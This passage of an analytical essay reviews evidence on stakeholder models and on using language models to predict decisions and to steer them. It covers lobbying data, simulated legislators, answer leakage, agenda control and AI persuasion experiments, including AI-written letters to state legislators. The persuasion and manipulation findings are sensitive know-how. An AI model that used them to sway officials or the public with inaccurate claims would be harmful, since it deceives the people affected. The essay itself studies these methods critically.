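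For Iran's leaders, the split closely matched the division between conservatives and reformers, and positions on six of seven issues followed it. The seventh issue divided the leaders differently, and Gabbay noted that the factions might realign if it became more salient. That issue would therefore interest an outsider who wanted to break up an Iranian coalition. Riker's method was to find an issue on which the other side disagrees, and the calculation helps with that search.

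US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, itself applied PORTEND to two case studies. That is better evidence of demand than a demonstration by the developers. But Gabbay, who led the project, reports no decision that followed from either study, and an Iranian realignment remained only a possibility.

The same grant paid for a separate simulation of militant groups, which suggests that pressure meant to isolate opponents can unite them. When the threat was low, the three largest groups each worked only with their own small allies. Beyond a critical level of threat, the one in the middle began to cooperate with both of the others, and at a still higher level all three worked closely together. Gabbay based the model on observations from Iraq but presented it as an initial version, so the exact thresholds mean little.

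Efird, the Sentia executive, later co-wrote the guide to the open-source KAPSARC toolkit. The toolkit's published study of China's state-owned energy companies is research by people outside the decision, not a record of a client who tried to change it. Open-source software may also leave fewer records of use than a consultancy, because people can run it without hiring anyone.

The CIA's recent chatbots imitate foreign leaders and answer analysts' questions. An analyst could use one to rehearse an argument before a diplomat tries it on the real president. This is closer to steering than a table of scores is, because it helps with what to say as well as whom to say it to. However, each chatbot imitates only one person and doesn't by itself calculate how the rest of a cabinet would react. A convincing answer is also no evidence that the leader would give the same one. A useful record would compare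 the chatbots' earlier answers with what the leaders then did.

### Companies

A company that pays for a forecast of a lawsuit or merger usually also wants help steering the outcome. Stokman, who co-created the exchange model, marketed his methods through a consultancy called Decide. Bueno de Mesquita's firm, Mesquita & Roundell, worked on litigation, mergers and regulation. It charged at least $50,000 for a project with two issues, according to the profile that the Hoover Institution republished.

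Figures for how much such advice achieves are rare, but in the profile Bueno de Mesquita says his firm's litigation settlements are on average 40 per cent better than the best result the client's own lawyers thought possible. For example, a company whose lawyers hoped to settle a claim for $10 million at best might pay $6 million.

The gain is measured against the lawyers' guess, and lawyers have good reason to be cautious when they tell a client what to expect. If the true best result was $7 million, most of the apparent gain comes from that caution. The profile omits how many cases the average covers and whether it includes those that went to trial. Clients who pay a large fee for a negotiating strategy may also negotiate harder, whether or not the model is good.

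A settlement that is better for the client can be worse for someone else. Union Carbide, a past client, wanted help with its defence after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The profile doesn't describe the advice or whether the company took it.

Bueno de Mesquita ruled out work on election campaigns and work for foreign clients whose aims were contrary to those of the US government. The firm would also refuse any client who wanted "to manipulate U.S. government policy", even if the firm agreed with the aim. That last rule seems to conflict with the firm's work on regulation. In his 2009 talk, he gave "trying to change a regulatory environment" as an example of the business problems he had set out to solve. The regulators may have been foreign, or he may have distinguished between a single ruling and a policy, but the public statements don't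 make this clear.

The free version of his software on his book's website makes forecasts but has little capacity for what he calls engineering, because he thought it risky to give that to apprentices. This suggests that he considers steering the more powerful use. It also means the public can test his forecasts far more easily than his advice.

### The British Aerospace merger

The best-known commercial case is British Aerospace's takeover of GEC's defence business, Marconi, in January 1999. The profile lists British Aerospace among past clients. In his reply to Tetlock, Bueno de Mesquita cites a *Financial Times* article of 23–24 January 1999 by Hugo Dixon and Alexander Nicoll, "How Project Super Bowl Won the Day", among examples of his models at work on difficult problems. He doesn't name the deal there, but the date and the client list suggest it was this one.

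British Aerospace got the deal it wanted. Grant and Ashbourne (1999) wrote in *The end of EADC* that the deal made it the third-largest defence company in the world. They also thought the deal might have ended a plan by the British, French and German leaders for a single European aerospace and defence company, since British Aerospace no longer needed a European merger to compete with the Americans. If a model did help to bring the deal about, it may also have helped the company upset the three governments' plan.

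But British Aerospace might well have won Marconi without any model. The Independent reported that GEC had put Marconi up for auction itself, and that Germany's Dasa moved at once to show its interest. British Aerospace therefore had to beat other bidders rather than persuade a reluctant owner to sell. It was also a large British company in an industry where governments care who owns the factories.

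Crediting the software with the deal would require knowing what British Aerospace planned before it hired the consultants, what they told it to do differently, and how GEC's directors made their choice. A project name and a satisfied client don't provide that information. Even a client's sincere testimony couldn't settle the question, because executives who have won a deal don't know what would have happened if they had ignored the advice.

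### Success without a comparison

Suppose a consultancy advises 100 clients and 65 get the outcome they wanted. The advice helped five if 60 would have got it anyway, or 35 if only 30 would have, but the client files would contain the same 65 successes in both cases.

Bueno de Mesquita's work on game theory explains why the cases that come to light can mislead. Allies fail to help a country under attack perhaps 70 per cent of the time, but he argues that this doesn't show alliances are unreliable. Attackers avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so the strongest alliances are never tested.

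Records can make steering look either more or less effective than it is. A company may hire consultants only when it thinks a dispute is winnable, and may follow only the advice that looks easy, which would make the advice seem more effective than it is. But the best steering may prevent a dispute from becoming public, and clients who broke the law or deceived somebody have another reason to keep quiet. A lack of documented successes is therefore weak evidence that steering doesn't work.

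Successful steering can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose a consultant's model forecasts that a regulator will block a merger, and also shows the company how to prevent that. The consultant can report an accurate forecast if the regulator blocks the merger, or successful advice if the regulator approves it. A high accuracy rate therefore doesn't support a claim of frequent steering unless the forecasts already accounted for what the clients would do.

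A company with many similar disputes could test the model's advice fairly. An insurer, for example, could randomly choose half of its claims to get the advice, then compare the settlements. Governments can't do that with an invasion or a succession. But before the event, they could record what the model predicts if they do nothing and if they follow its advice, and afterwards record what they did. For the Iraqi election, the Senturion study gives a forecast and a set of alternatives, but nobody tried the alternatives, so there is no result to compare with them.

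## How well language models read and predict stakeholders

Expert interviews are slow and usually cover one issue at a time, so clients have mostly commissioned stakeholder models for single disputes. If a language model could fill in the scores from documents, anyone could model every bill in a legislature at once. Researchers have found good evidence that language models can work out what each actor wants, mixed evidence that they can predict the decision, and poor evidence that they can simulate how actors respond to one another.

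### Positions in lobbying reports

US lobbyists must file quarterly reports naming the bills they worked on, but the reports often leave out whether the client supported or opposed them. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill in the missing positions for 2009 to 2022.

A keyword filter reduced about 1.4 million lines of text that mentioned a bill to those with words such as "endorse" or "defeat". GPT-4 then labelled each remaining line as support, oppose, amend or monitor, or set it aside if the position was unclear.

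For the unclear cases, Kim and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between things. These links connected groups to the lobbyists they hired and the bills they lobbied on, bills to their sponsors, and lobbyists to the legislators they used to work with. If two groups usually lobby alike and one has stated its position on a bill, the network can infer the other's position. They kept only the predictions with a probability above 0.9.

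| Position | From the text | From the network |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 25,099 | 54,204 |
| Oppose | 5,706 | 5,456 |
| Amend or monitor | 51,616 | 137,023 |
| Total | 82,421 | 196,683 |

The result covers 12,032 groups and 42,475 bills, far more than any team could cover by interview.

The labels from the text look reliable. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 96.9 per cent of 391 test lines, but these were easy cases because two researchers had already independently given each line the same label. In a tougher check, 91 per cent of 1,182 positions matched those recorded by MapLight, a non-profit that collects groups' positions by hand from sources such as websites and press releases.

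The network supplied 70 per cent of the positions and is less reliable. In testing, before the researchers discarded its less confident predictions, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time. It was worst at spotting opposition, which is a serious weakness for anyone planning a campaign, who most needs to know who the opponents are. The network also used each bill's final status as an input. This is harmless in a history of lobbying, but a forecast built on these positions would partly rely on the outcome it was meant to predict, and the network may do worse on pending bills.

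Two-thirds of the positions are "amend or monitor", which shows that a group is interested but not what it wants. Even "support" is much less precise than a number on a scale from 0 to 100. The reports can also arrive too late to be useful. On bills that the president vetoed, recorded opposition rose sharply only after the bills had passed the floor.

### Salience and clout

A stakeholder model also needs scores for each actor's salience and clout. No published study appears to compare a language model's scores for either with experts' scores.

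Some researchers already propose automating such work. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using language models when a shock disrupts the usual measurements. Pitz and Ferraz describe crisis-analysis software in *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), in which machine-assisted extraction supplements or replaces manual expert workshops. Their paper defines the method in detail, but that doesn't show whether the extracted scores are right.

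Salience is hard to read from documents because an actor can talk a lot about an issue it would readily trade away, or fight a rule in private and say nothing about it publicly. Public sources on the same group can also conflict. Kim and colleagues placed groups on a single political scale based on the groups' positions. Across 218 groups, the correlation with an established scale based on campaign donations was only 0.19.

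How much this gap matters depends on the use. A rough forecast may need little more than the actors' positions, as in the EU debt-rule disputes, and language models can often supply those. But a difference of a few points in salience can change which actor appears pivotal, and nobody has shown that a language model can score salience that precisely. A simple test would be to have a model score the actors from documents before a decision, while experts score them separately.

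### Predicting what happens to AI policies

PolicyCast, a system built by Le and colleagues, uses 1,260 AI policies from around the world and 711 published expert analyses to test predictions. For each policy, a language model receives a summary and predicts whether it will pass, which stakeholders it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. Official records show which policies passed. The reference answers about stakeholders come partly from human researchers and partly from another language model that read the expert analyses.

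Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether 99 bills would pass, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method gets right, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Text plus earlier events | 0.89 |

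A language model that read the bill did worse than a rule that ignored the bill's contents. The rule works because Congress passes few bills. The researchers found 558 AI-related bills in Congress, of which 14 became law.

Adding earlier events put the language model ahead of the rule by only 0.03, or between two and four of the 99 bills. The whole improvement came from the bills with recorded events, just over a third of the total. Hindsight may also have helped, because a writer who knows that a bill passed will tend to mention the events that led up to it. When the researchers checked the events for a sample of policies, they found that 229 came from analyses published after the bill. A version with several cooperating agents scored 0.96, but 64 per cent of the bills came before the end of its models' training, so the results may have been in their training data.

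A small model did better on stakeholders than much larger ones. Le and colleagues used a single graphics card to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, or train it further, on examples from earlier policies. They gave two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, only written instructions. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Model | Who is affected | Gain or loss |
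|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Showing the larger models similar earlier policies raised their scores for who is affected only to 0.42 and 0.43.

Some of the small model's lead may come from learning patterns in the automatic labelling that both the training and test answers drew on, which it could do without learning anything about politics. On a separate test with named organisations and human-researched answers, fine-tuning raised the score for gain or loss only from 0.61 to 0.69. Still, the result suggests that a small lobby group with good past examples wouldn't need the most expensive model.

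Many simulations give each stakeholder its own *agent*, a separate run of the language model that plays that actor. In PolicyCast, a single prompt about all the stakeholders together beat separate agents by 0.07 to 0.12 on gains and losses, for all three models tested. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02.

A joint prompt probably helps because the model can compare the actors. But that prompt also asked for a neutral analyst's view, while each agent had to reason only from its own interests, so comparing the two setups doesn't isolate the cause. Detailed descriptions of what each actor wants and fears didn't reliably help the agents. They cut DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45, but adding 16 worked examples from earlier policies raised it to 0.72.

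### Simulated legislators

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had language models play 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes from 2024. Each prompt contained the member's name, age, country, national party and European group, and speeches from the debate with the names of people and parties removed. The model then voted for or against, or abstained.

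The best model had an F1 score of 0.793, weighted by how common each kind of vote was. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, since 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour. The model identified the majority position within a European group in 86 per cent of cases. It did worst on groups at the left and right edges of the chamber and almost never predicted an abstention. These gaps matter for steering because a member who might abstain is often the one worth approaching.

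Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side. In the version they used for this test, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model based its votes mostly on who the member was, and national party was the strongest clue. That is a sensible way to predict a vote, but a simulation whose results barely change when every argument is reversed can't show which argument would change a real member's mind.

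*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates more of the process with newer, small open models. Its agents sit on committees, negotiate budgets with officials and receive offers of contributions from interest groups. The researchers can turn one part off and rerun everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a real parliament. They report that the agents reproduced some patterns known from political science.

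The 100 bills in PoliticalSim's parliamentary stage are fictional, so its results cannot be checked against real votes. The researchers also built in much of the agents' behaviour. For example, the payoff for a legislator elected by a district is 70 per cent local interest and 30 per cent party position, and the researchers instruct the agent to consider both. PoliticalSim can test what follows from a theory of politics, much as the voting models do, but it cannot predict how a particular committee will vote.

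### Simulated coalitions

PolicyCast's agents can also propose joint action to one another. In its simulation of a 2024 US government programme to give researchers computing power, the agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. The simulation correctly identified both companies as participants, but they contributed separately rather than as partners.

The instructions given to simulated agents can determine which coalitions form, so a consultant could change the result a client sees by changing the instructions. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on semiconductor exports, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which linked an American actor with a Chinese one. When the agents were asked for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions linked American and Chinese actors.

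Le and colleagues then checked whether the agents were persuading one another. In 121 cases where an agent had accepted a partner's proposal, they returned the agent to the same starting point and varied what it read. A second language model judged whether the agent took the proposed action, without knowing which version the agent had read.

| What the agent read | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
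| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an option, with no pitch | 40.5% |

The third version shows that the agents took the action more often because the prompt mentioned it, and that the pitch's arguments added no measurable effect. Someone who had run only the first two versions would have concluded that the pitch made the action six times as likely.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rehearse a lobbying campaign on simulated officials. Suppose a company tests a letter on a simulated minister, who agrees to a later start date for the new standards. The simulated minister may have agreed only because the letter mentioned a later date. A real minister probably knows about that option already, and also has officials to consult, promises to keep and reasons to distrust the sender. As a minimum check, the company could rerun the simulation with the letter's arguments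 removed. The replay used one model from around 2024 and only proposals that agents had accepted before, so newer models may respond more to arguments, but that would not show that people respond to the same arguments.

Agents' reports of being persuaded are also unreliable. In three ten-round discussions of the export controls, no agent changed its recorded stance, but agents running on Qwen2.5-72B reported 13 times that they had changed position. In 12 of those cases, they had just restated their old position.

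In other settings, agents agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each agent with one human participant's initial answer. The agent groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in ordinary chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was just as large among groups with matched participation. When Shao changed the puzzle so the models couldn't rely on a memorised answer, the agent groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

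These figures don't carry over directly to politics, because nobody loses money or votes by conceding a logic puzzle. Some evidence does suggest a similar drift in politics. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study by Bandaru and colleagues in which debating agents converged on left-leaning positions even when the researchers had given them opposing identities.

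Whether agents change their answers may depend largely on the discussion format. In PolicyCast, agents that had to rebut opposing answers changed 4 per cent of their own over 20 rounds, compared with 17 per cent for agents that only read everyone's answers. A simulated deadlock or coalition could therefore result more from the format than from the dispute being simulated.

### Leaked answers

Many of these tests ask about decisions that have already been made, and a language model may have read the result during training. A common remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. They compared questions settled before every model's training cutoff with questions settled after every cutoff.

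The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the older questions. It removed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the cut-off date, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

Another comparison makes it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to January 2025, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, with training data up to September 2024. The two models were about equally accurate on questions too recent to be in either one's training data.

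PolicyCast may also have this problem. Le and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, which has a stated training cut-off of September 2021, six questions about events from 2023 onwards, and four of its answers contained terms specific to the real outcome. The model may have guessed these terms from the wording of the questions, but its scores on policies from 2024 and later are less reliable than the cut-off date suggests.

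Web search can leak answers to a model even when they are not in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that date filters let through old pages with later updates and links to newer stories. Stricter filters can greatly reduce these leaks, and *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 137 of 10,000 filtered results, or 1.37 per cent, still revealed a later fact. But if the leaks were spread evenly, a forecast that used 50 results would still have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one leak.

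### Current models and future events

Forecasts of future events avoid this problem, and current AI systems do very well on them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. The institute also acknowledges this limitation.

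In a newer contest, people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

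These systems are far stronger than the models in PolicyCast and the European Parliament study, so those studies' weak results on predicting decisions may be out of date. They also set a new standard for stakeholder models to meet, because a client who wants only a forecast could ask an AI system directly and skip the table of scores. Testing both methods on the same decisions would show whether the table still adds anything.

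Boards and regulators may be harder to forecast than these results suggest. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on or forecast events, and entrants receive the current market estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than the estimate they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it by August. The superforecasters hadn't either. Most boardroom decisions have no market, so an AI system would have to forecast them without such an estimate.

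### Forecasting what a change would do

A client who wants to steer a decision needs to know what would happen if something changed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast might estimate how long the car-emissions delay will be if Ireland switches to ten years, while a causal forecast would estimate how much longer the delay will be *because* Ireland switches. The answers can differ because whatever moves Ireland, such as a slump in car sales, may also be moving Germany.

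Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds that can be replayed. One is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers paused each of eight games at turn 60 and continued it 1,000 times with different random events to estimate the true probability of each outcome. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened after the pause, and asked again.

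When the fact made a clear difference to the true probability, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Their average squared error after the revision was equivalent to missing by about 34 percentage points. A forecast that ignored the fact and used how often similar things happened in the other games missed by about 25 points, and no model did better. In the car-emissions case, a car maker would learn from the right direction that winning over Ireland helps, which it could have guessed, but not whether the gain is eight days or three years.

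The models did better at forecasting the effect of a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. This was a causal test, because the researchers ran the simulation both with and without the campaign. But the spread of a disease follows well-known equations, and no equations predict a committee's behavior as reliably. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so they might do better at a higher one.

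## What experiments show about agendas, persuasion and negotiation

A campaigner who knows which change would alter a decision still has to bring that change about. Researchers have tested setting the voting agenda, persuasion and negotiation as ways to do this. Persuasion has been studied far more than the other two, but nearly all of that research concerns members of the public, who have no vote in the decisions that stakeholder models usually cover.

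### A ballot for a flying club

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. Plott and Levine (1978) explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members held strong and conflicting opinions about the rest. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed a ballot to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

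A chair who exploits the cycles in McKelvey's theorem puts up one proposal after another until the chair's preferred option wins. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, instead traced their influence on the flying club's ballot to the way an agenda groups the options. An early vote on a general question, such as how many planes to own, eliminates a group of fleets, and members must vote without knowing which of the remaining fleets will win.

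An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 members must decide whether a fleet will have six planes or seven, and whether it will include a large plane or only small ones. The most expensive option, seven planes including a large one, is the first choice of 35 members and the last choice of the other 65.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
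| 25 | Six, all small | Six, one large | Seven, all small | Seven, one large |
| 20 | Six, one large | Six, all small | Seven, all small | Seven, one large |
| 20 | Seven, all small | Six, all small | Six, one large | Seven, one large |
| 35 | Seven, one large | Seven, all small | Six, one large | Six, all small |

When voting on a general question, each member chooses the option that includes their favourite fleet. If members first vote on how many planes to own, seven wins by 55 to 45. They then reject the large plane by 65 to 35, and the club gets seven small planes. If they first vote on whether to include a large plane, they approve it by 55 to 45 and then choose six planes over seven by 65 to 35. The club gets six planes, one of them large, although 55 members would have preferred seven small ones. Seven small planes would beat any other fleet in a head-to-head vote, so there is no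 voting cycle.

If the members showed their preferences by a show of hands before the meeting, the plan would fail at the second ballot. The 35 members who want the most expensive fleet would see that it couldn't win, vote against the large plane, and get their second choice. Steering a group this way therefore works only if the person doing it knows the members' preferences and the members don't know one another's.

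Nobody can say what the real club would have chosen with a different ballot. Levine and Plott also ran several series of laboratory experiments and concluded that controlling only the agenda can be enough to control a decision "within a range of circumstances", though they didn't know the limits of that range. The club was probably well within it, because it had hundreds of options and a single meeting. A board choosing between two bidders gives whoever sets the agenda much less room to influence the result.

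In a later laboratory experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees vote on a series of proposals that everyone knew in advance. Members traded votes, and the trades helped the early proposals, probably because a member whose proposal comes first receives support before having to return it. Chairs who could set the order used that power to their own advantage, yet the others hardly punished them. The chairs repaid support more often than ordinary members did, which seems to have made the others more tolerant.

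Repeated dealings may not keep a manipulative chair in check, because a chair who returns favours may be able to go on exploiting the agenda for years. A different voting rule might do more to limit the chair's influence. In laboratory tests that gave voters a bonus vote to use where they chose, the bonus vote affected the results, but the chair's control of the agenda's order made almost no difference to payoffs.

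### Conversations that change opinions

A language model can help a chair find a useful ballot, but most people who want to influence an institution don't control its agenda and have to argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, opinion ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in a control group that had no such conversation.

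A conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 10.5 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. Lobbying letters may be less persuasive than conversation too, since they give no chance to answer a reader's objections.

The most effective instruction told the model to give people facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Some techniques that campaigners regard well, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than that simple instruction.

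Extra training on persuasion helped too. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, which predicts how far each reply would move the listener, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still relied on a large one to select its replies. A lobbyist would also struggle to repeat the training on officials, since nobody has tens of thousands of conversations with ministers and a measure of how each one changed the minister's mind.

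When models gave more facts, they also got more of them wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A company that asks only for the most persuasive case could therefore deceive an official without intending to or gaining from the deception.

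### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

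| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to a debater's speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, so the coaching may not have helped.

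The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write shorter replies more slowly. Without those limits, it produced 294-word replies almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Groups of persuaders that made more claims shifted opinion further, which fits the earlier finding about facts. But the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

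Lobbyists seldom have to write in a hurry. A trade association can spend a week on a briefing and include as many facts as a minister will read, so AI might save it a good deal of money without making the briefing more persuasive. Campaign advertisements are also prepared in advance, and they perform better against AI than people typing live do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so a current one might be more persuasive than the videos.

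When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that wins over an official in January may have little effect on a vote in November unless somebody keeps talking to them, but the effect of a conversation just before the vote wouldn't need to last.

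### From opinions to actions

Someone steering an institution needs its members to act, for example by voting or signing, so their agreement is useful only if it leads to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this by having AI models encourage 14,779 people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The models got people to act, but the study found no evidence that conversations which changed opinions more also changed behaviour more. The best strategy for changing opinions changed behaviour less than all eight strategies aimed at behaviour. A lobby that chooses messages by how much they shift opinion may therefore miss the ones that are better at getting members to act.

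The experiments with expert persuaders included a similar test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a real action, but the participants had far less at stake than a legislator who breaks with their party.

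### Whether tailoring helps

A stakeholder model contains information about each actor, so one obvious use is to tailor a message to each of them. The evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is weaker than the technique's reputation suggests.

The best-known result in favour comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people for short debates against another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that the participant would agree more with it after the debate were 81 per cent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. When GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81).

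That figure compares GPT-4 with the details against a human without them, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using a machine. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of tailoring. The article originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that tailoring raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a range from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise, so the true effect could be large or zero.

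In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' demographic details were persuasive, but no more so than its generic messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stressed that they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected later experiments to find some benefit from tailoring.

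The 2025 experiments with 76,977 people did find one, and it was tiny.

| Experiment | What the AI knew about the person | Extra effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, 2024 | Demographic details | None found |
| Debates, corrected in 2026 | Six personal details | Odds up 49% (range −3% to +128%) |
| Conversations, 2025 | Opening opinion and reasons for it; in some versions also nine personal and political details | 0.43 points (range 0.22 to 0.64) |

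The three results are compatible, because the debate study was too small to rule out a very modest effect. The large experiments deserve the most weight. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, including training on personal data, and none added more than one point in any experiment, while telling the model to use facts added more than two points.

Age and party explain little about why a particular minister is holding out, but a stakeholder analyst may know that she promised a factory in her district two years' notice. An offer that lets her keep that promise could matter much more than a change of tone. None of these experiments tested that kind of tailoring. The experiments also don't reduce the value of knowing whom to approach, since a generic letter to Dublin is more useful than a tailored one to Paris if Ireland is pivotal.

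### Letters to state legislators

One field experiment did involve officials who vote on policy. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then had GPT-3 write more using those letters as examples. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

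The reply rates for the two kinds of letter differed by only 2 per cent overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they got fewer, by up to 4 per cent. GPT-3 made some mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as introducing Rebecca Johnson as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

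A reply suggests that an office took the writer for a real constituent, but it doesn't show that the legislator read the letter, changed their mind or voted differently. Kreps and Kriner didn't measure any of those. They worried that floods of plausible letters would make an issue seem to matter to more voters than it does, which in a stakeholder model would mean overstating its salience. Legislators may respond by ignoring all such mail, which would hurt honest constituents as well.

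No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can change the views of serving officials or legislative staff, and none of the persuasion experiments above set out to recruit company directors. Applying the public's results directly to these groups gives implausible results. Among people who had opposed the AI's side, 48 per cent supported it after the conversation. If a board of nine opposed a merger by five votes to four, and each of the five opponents had an independent 48 per cent chance of switching, at least one would switch 96 per cent of the time, and the merger would go through. Real directors are not that easy to persuade, because they have usually heard the main arguments, they have duties and allies, and they have to explain a change of mind to colleagues.

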